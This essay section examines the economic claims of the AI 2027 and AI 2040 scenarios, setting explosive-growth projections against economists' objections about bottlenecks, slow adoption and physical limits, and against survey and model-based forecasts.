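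The Dow Jones index passes one million in late 2029 in the Race ending. It stood at about 48,000 at the end of 2025, so it would have to rise about 21-fold in four years, doubling roughly every eleven months, in line with the growth in output. The gains would be very uneven, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. In the Slowdown ending, billionaires become trillionaires, everyone has enough, and goods that robots cannot make more of, such as Manhattan penthouses, become even less affordable.

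Political power could become more unequal too. In the Slowdown ending, nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, much as some states depend on oil revenue. Binder argues that governments have answered to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines replace people in both roles, people keep their income only as long as those in power choose to pay it.

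### The economy of *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. In this "Plan A", America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s. The team does not present the plan as a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

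GDP is still growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. At that rate, output doubles in about thirteen and a half months. The countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. The phrase "economic growth roughly doubling every year" in the episode's introduction refers to output, not the growth rate. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is between seven and eight doublings in ten years.

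Like Binder, *AI 2040* gets this growth without superintelligence. In both cases, the growth depends on replacing nearly all human labour, including physical labour. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this decade could still expect the economy to double every year or two, though probably later.

In *AI 2027*, governments create special economic zones to escape regulation. *AI 2040* instead has countries confine AI-driven growth to zones that all sides monitor closely, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). One aim is to prevent a new arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

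By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with roughly half the population today. A "citizen's dividend" replaces their wages. Alexander reports that it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would expand about 3.4-fold. The dividend is tied to computing power, so the $1.6 million figure probably reflects rapid growth in computing more than how many homes or meals a person could buy. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that people would feel incredibly wealthy and could live in new apartment buildings built by robots. He expects society to change more slowly than the economy, because people would still think at human speed.

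## Can an economy grow that fast? Economists' objections and the replies

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Economists often call growth explosive when it reaches about 30%, and the robot economy in *AI 2027* grows by more than 100%. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Economists have debated for years whether AI could make an economy grow that fast, but they seem to have written little about *AI 2027* itself.

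One group of economists, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), does name *AI 2027*. Their *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* lists it, without criticism, among the accounts that resemble the most extreme of their three scenarios. The critics who name *AI 2027* mostly come from other fields. *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, an article in the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objects that it gives no references for comparing AI to the industrial revolution and ignores studies of productivity. In *Superintelligence soon*, a review of the sequel, *AI 2040*, for a newsletter that favours faster growth, Pethokoukis (2026) writes that "the economic argument isn't great", even for readers who accept the technological one. The economists' objections below are therefore about very fast growth in general and apply to *AI 2027* only by extension.

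### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the standard argument that bottlenecks limit growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Most production needs many different tasks that cannot replace one another. A hospital with free, perfect diagnosis still needs people to lift patients and clean wards. As AI makes some tasks cheap, the remaining ones make up a larger share of costs and limit total output. In later work, Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links.

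A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that total output is the harmonic mean of the output of every task:

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*y* across all tasks)

Here *y* is the output of a single task. If every *y* is 1, total output is 1. If AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/*y* falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the rest, so total output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). Output doubles when AI takes over half the tasks and rises tenfold when it takes over 90%. Each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the tasks people still do, so the human share of tasks has to halve every year for the economy to double every year.

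This version leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)², which is 4 at 50% and 100 at 90%. Programmers cannot quickly become electricians, so the real gain would probably be between the two estimates.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how strongly weak links hold back growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they find that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The same article points out that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Because the model is fitted to past automation, it does not include the possibility that machines will do all human work within five years.

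But weak links do not rule out fast growth. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Charles Jones also co-wrote, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, even though the paper combines tasks in the same way as the harmonic mean above. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, but the two papers also make very different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over tasks.

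The reply on behalf of *AI 2027* is that capable robots push *s* towards 1. When *s* reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite answer, because no human task remains as a bottleneck. Growth then depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, describe this as capital that can "self-replicate". They also consider AI that does research and so lets capital "self-improve", and conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably allow both.

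People may always prefer human nurses, judges and musicians, and the law may require them. That would limit GDP as a whole, but it matters much less inside the robot economy, where the main customer for a robot-built machine is another factory. The bottleneck argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that everyone becomes rich by 2029 than to the claim that factories multiply. It also implies that the scenario needs robots, because superintelligence confined to data centres would leave every physical task as a bottleneck.

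### Firms, laws and habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. After a method is invented, companies must build useful products with it and organisations must change how they work. The pace depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the new motors.

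In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to explain their growth forecasts. Those who expected only modest growth from transformative technology most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to noticeably raise productivity.

The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025), argued that people were already using chatbots in high-stakes work such as medicine and law, without waiting for their institutions to catch up. This is a fair point about how quickly people start using AI, but they may use it for only a small part of their work. Korinek and colleagues cite census figures showing that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI was doing about a tenth of the work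 it could do, or 1.4% of all work.

*AI 2027*'s forecast for 2028 relies on bypassing existing institutions. A new factory in a special economic zone has no old layout to tear out, no established routines and few rules, so it avoids most of what slowed the adoption of the electric motor. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that governments could give the AIs some desert and let them fill it with factories. He concedes that the AIs might first have to use existing car plants in ordinary cities, staffed by people, though a small zone could cover a few blocks of Detroit.

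Like Binder, he expects rivalry between countries to make governments agree. In his example, a country that automates fully grows by 50% a year and one that automates half-heartedly grows by 25%, so the slower country would fall behind by a factor of about two and a half in five years. This is a good reason to allow zones if a rival is already building them, but a weaker reason to go first. Voters could also object to robot factories, as they have to data centres. Zones also do little for the hospitals, schools and offices outside them, which make up most of a rich economy.

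### Experiments, materials and construction

Even with no rules to follow, builders have to wait for concrete to set and ore to arrive. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman made a related objection to the research half of *AI 2027*. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Newman calculated that the forecast requires AI research to go about 250 times faster, which is possible only if almost every step speeds up by that much.

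In their roundup of reactions to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse an answer from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no hard-to-automate research tasks are left. He accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck, but he thinks AIs with much better judgement about which experiments to run could get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips.

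This answer works less well for factories, where physical processes take up much of the time. *AI 2027* assumes a fivefold speed-up over the wartime pace. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if at least 80% of the wartime schedule went on things better thinking could remove, such as planning, design, poor coordination and mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Tesla built its Shanghai plant about two to four times faster than most factories are built, but the wartime effort was already exceptionally fast. Alexander attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. A superintelligence would mainly improve on the managers, because the builders of Willow Run already had the rest. Better designs might help more, for instance by using parts that existing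 machines can make, but that is a guess.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left the research group Epoch AI to found a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs, share some of these doubts about research but still take explosive growth seriously. Karger and colleagues report that in 2024 the two gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They think most of the gain would come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that automating research would add less because researchers also need equipment, experiments and practical experience. On this view, large economic changes would come before superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027* they come after it.

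Korinek and colleagues' model partly supports this view. In its extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. Research speeds up little because it still depends on physical tasks. However, the model leaves out important ways in which better research leads to more automation, which in turn improves research. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably too low, so the model cannot show whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

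### What economists forecast when asked

For a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy groups, 38 forecasters with proven records of accuracy and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They gave overall forecasts for the American economy, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

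In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts were:

| | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
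|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Output growing at 3.5% a year doubles in twenty years, while the robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in less than one. The AI specialists forecast annual growth of 5.3% for the years before 2050 in the rapid scenario, and no group's forecast came close to 30%. The forecast job losses are also far smaller than the near-total loss of work in the story's 2029. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

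These growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with the technology they assume. In 2050, the economy under rapid progress is only 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. In the harmonic-mean model, AI could produce that gain by making a fifth of tasks free. Yet the economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by then, and the scenario includes robots that can staff whole factories. An economy with such robots could grow as slowly as 3.5% a year only if it made little use of them for twenty years, or if something else held it back. The economists mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and social unrest.

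The survey has weaknesses that may have kept the forecasts low. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed slower progress in robotics. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The AI in the survey's rapid scenario is also less capable than the superintelligence that runs the factories in *AI 2027*.

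The medians also come with considerable uncertainty. The economists' pooled forecasts for rapid progress give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, and a one-in-ten chance that growth will exceed 8.4%.

### Anthropic's three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculate what would follow from different assumptions about AI, rather than asking people for forecasts. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company that sells AI.

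| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it takes on, does 90% of them without a human partner and creates no new tasks for people. Growth of 15.4% would still double output only about every four and a half years. But the model includes no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. In *AI 2027*, robots drive most of the growth.

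The model can also be used to check AI 2027's job figures for October 2027, when AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs of 2024 and unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year. In the model's "substantial" scenario, AI is involved in about a fifth of cognitive work by 2030, and unemployment is 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. A large AI share of work can therefore coincide with a small rise in unemployment, at least when the change takes several years and AI also creates some new work.

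The date is harder to defend. Even on the extreme path, the model's formulas have AI doing only about a tenth of cognitive work in October 2027. Cognitive tasks are not quite the same as remote jobs, but *AI 2027* clearly assumes much faster adoption than the most extreme case these economists considered.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and capital owners receive the whole increase in GDP. Cognitive workers earn less, while other workers earn more because their labour becomes scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would cover the cognitive workers' losses. The generous payments in *AI 2027* would therefore be affordable. But the economists note that after past disruptions, such as Chinese import competition, governments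 mostly did not compensate the losers on that scale.

### Disagreements about AI and about the economy

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. The economist Tom Cunningham collects them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, with AI adding about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total productivity gain would be about 0.7% over the decade.

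Much of the difference between Acemoglu and *AI 2027* comes from these assumptions about AI. But even if companies automated half of all tasks, with the same savings on each, the total gain would be less than 8% over ten years. Explosive growth also requires AI to do the work at a small fraction of today's cost, and the number of machines to multiply.

*GATE* (2025), near the top of Cunningham's list, is an Epoch AI model in which growing computing power automates more and more tasks. With its standard settings, it predicts growth of about 30% a year by 2035. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* makes the model more cautious by adding investor uncertainty, difficulty in moving workers between jobs, and benefits of AI development that its developers don't capture. Growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. Erdil, the model's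 lead author, does not expect 30% average growth in America over the next ten years. He thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive and that the model may be wrong.

Cunningham has argued that people largely agree on the economics and mainly dispute how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with the economists in their study and found that most of the variation in forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%.

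So these economists disagree mainly about economics. That does not explain why they differ from Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss such views.

The bottleneck objection is largely a disagreement about what AI and robots can do, because it is much weaker if machines can do every task. Whether a superintelligence could build factories five times faster is an engineering question. The objection about slow adoption depends less on what machines can do. In the rapid scenario, machines already outperform people at most work, and the median economist still expects 3.5% growth. More capable AI might not change that forecast unless companies and governments reorganise around it much faster than they did around electricity.
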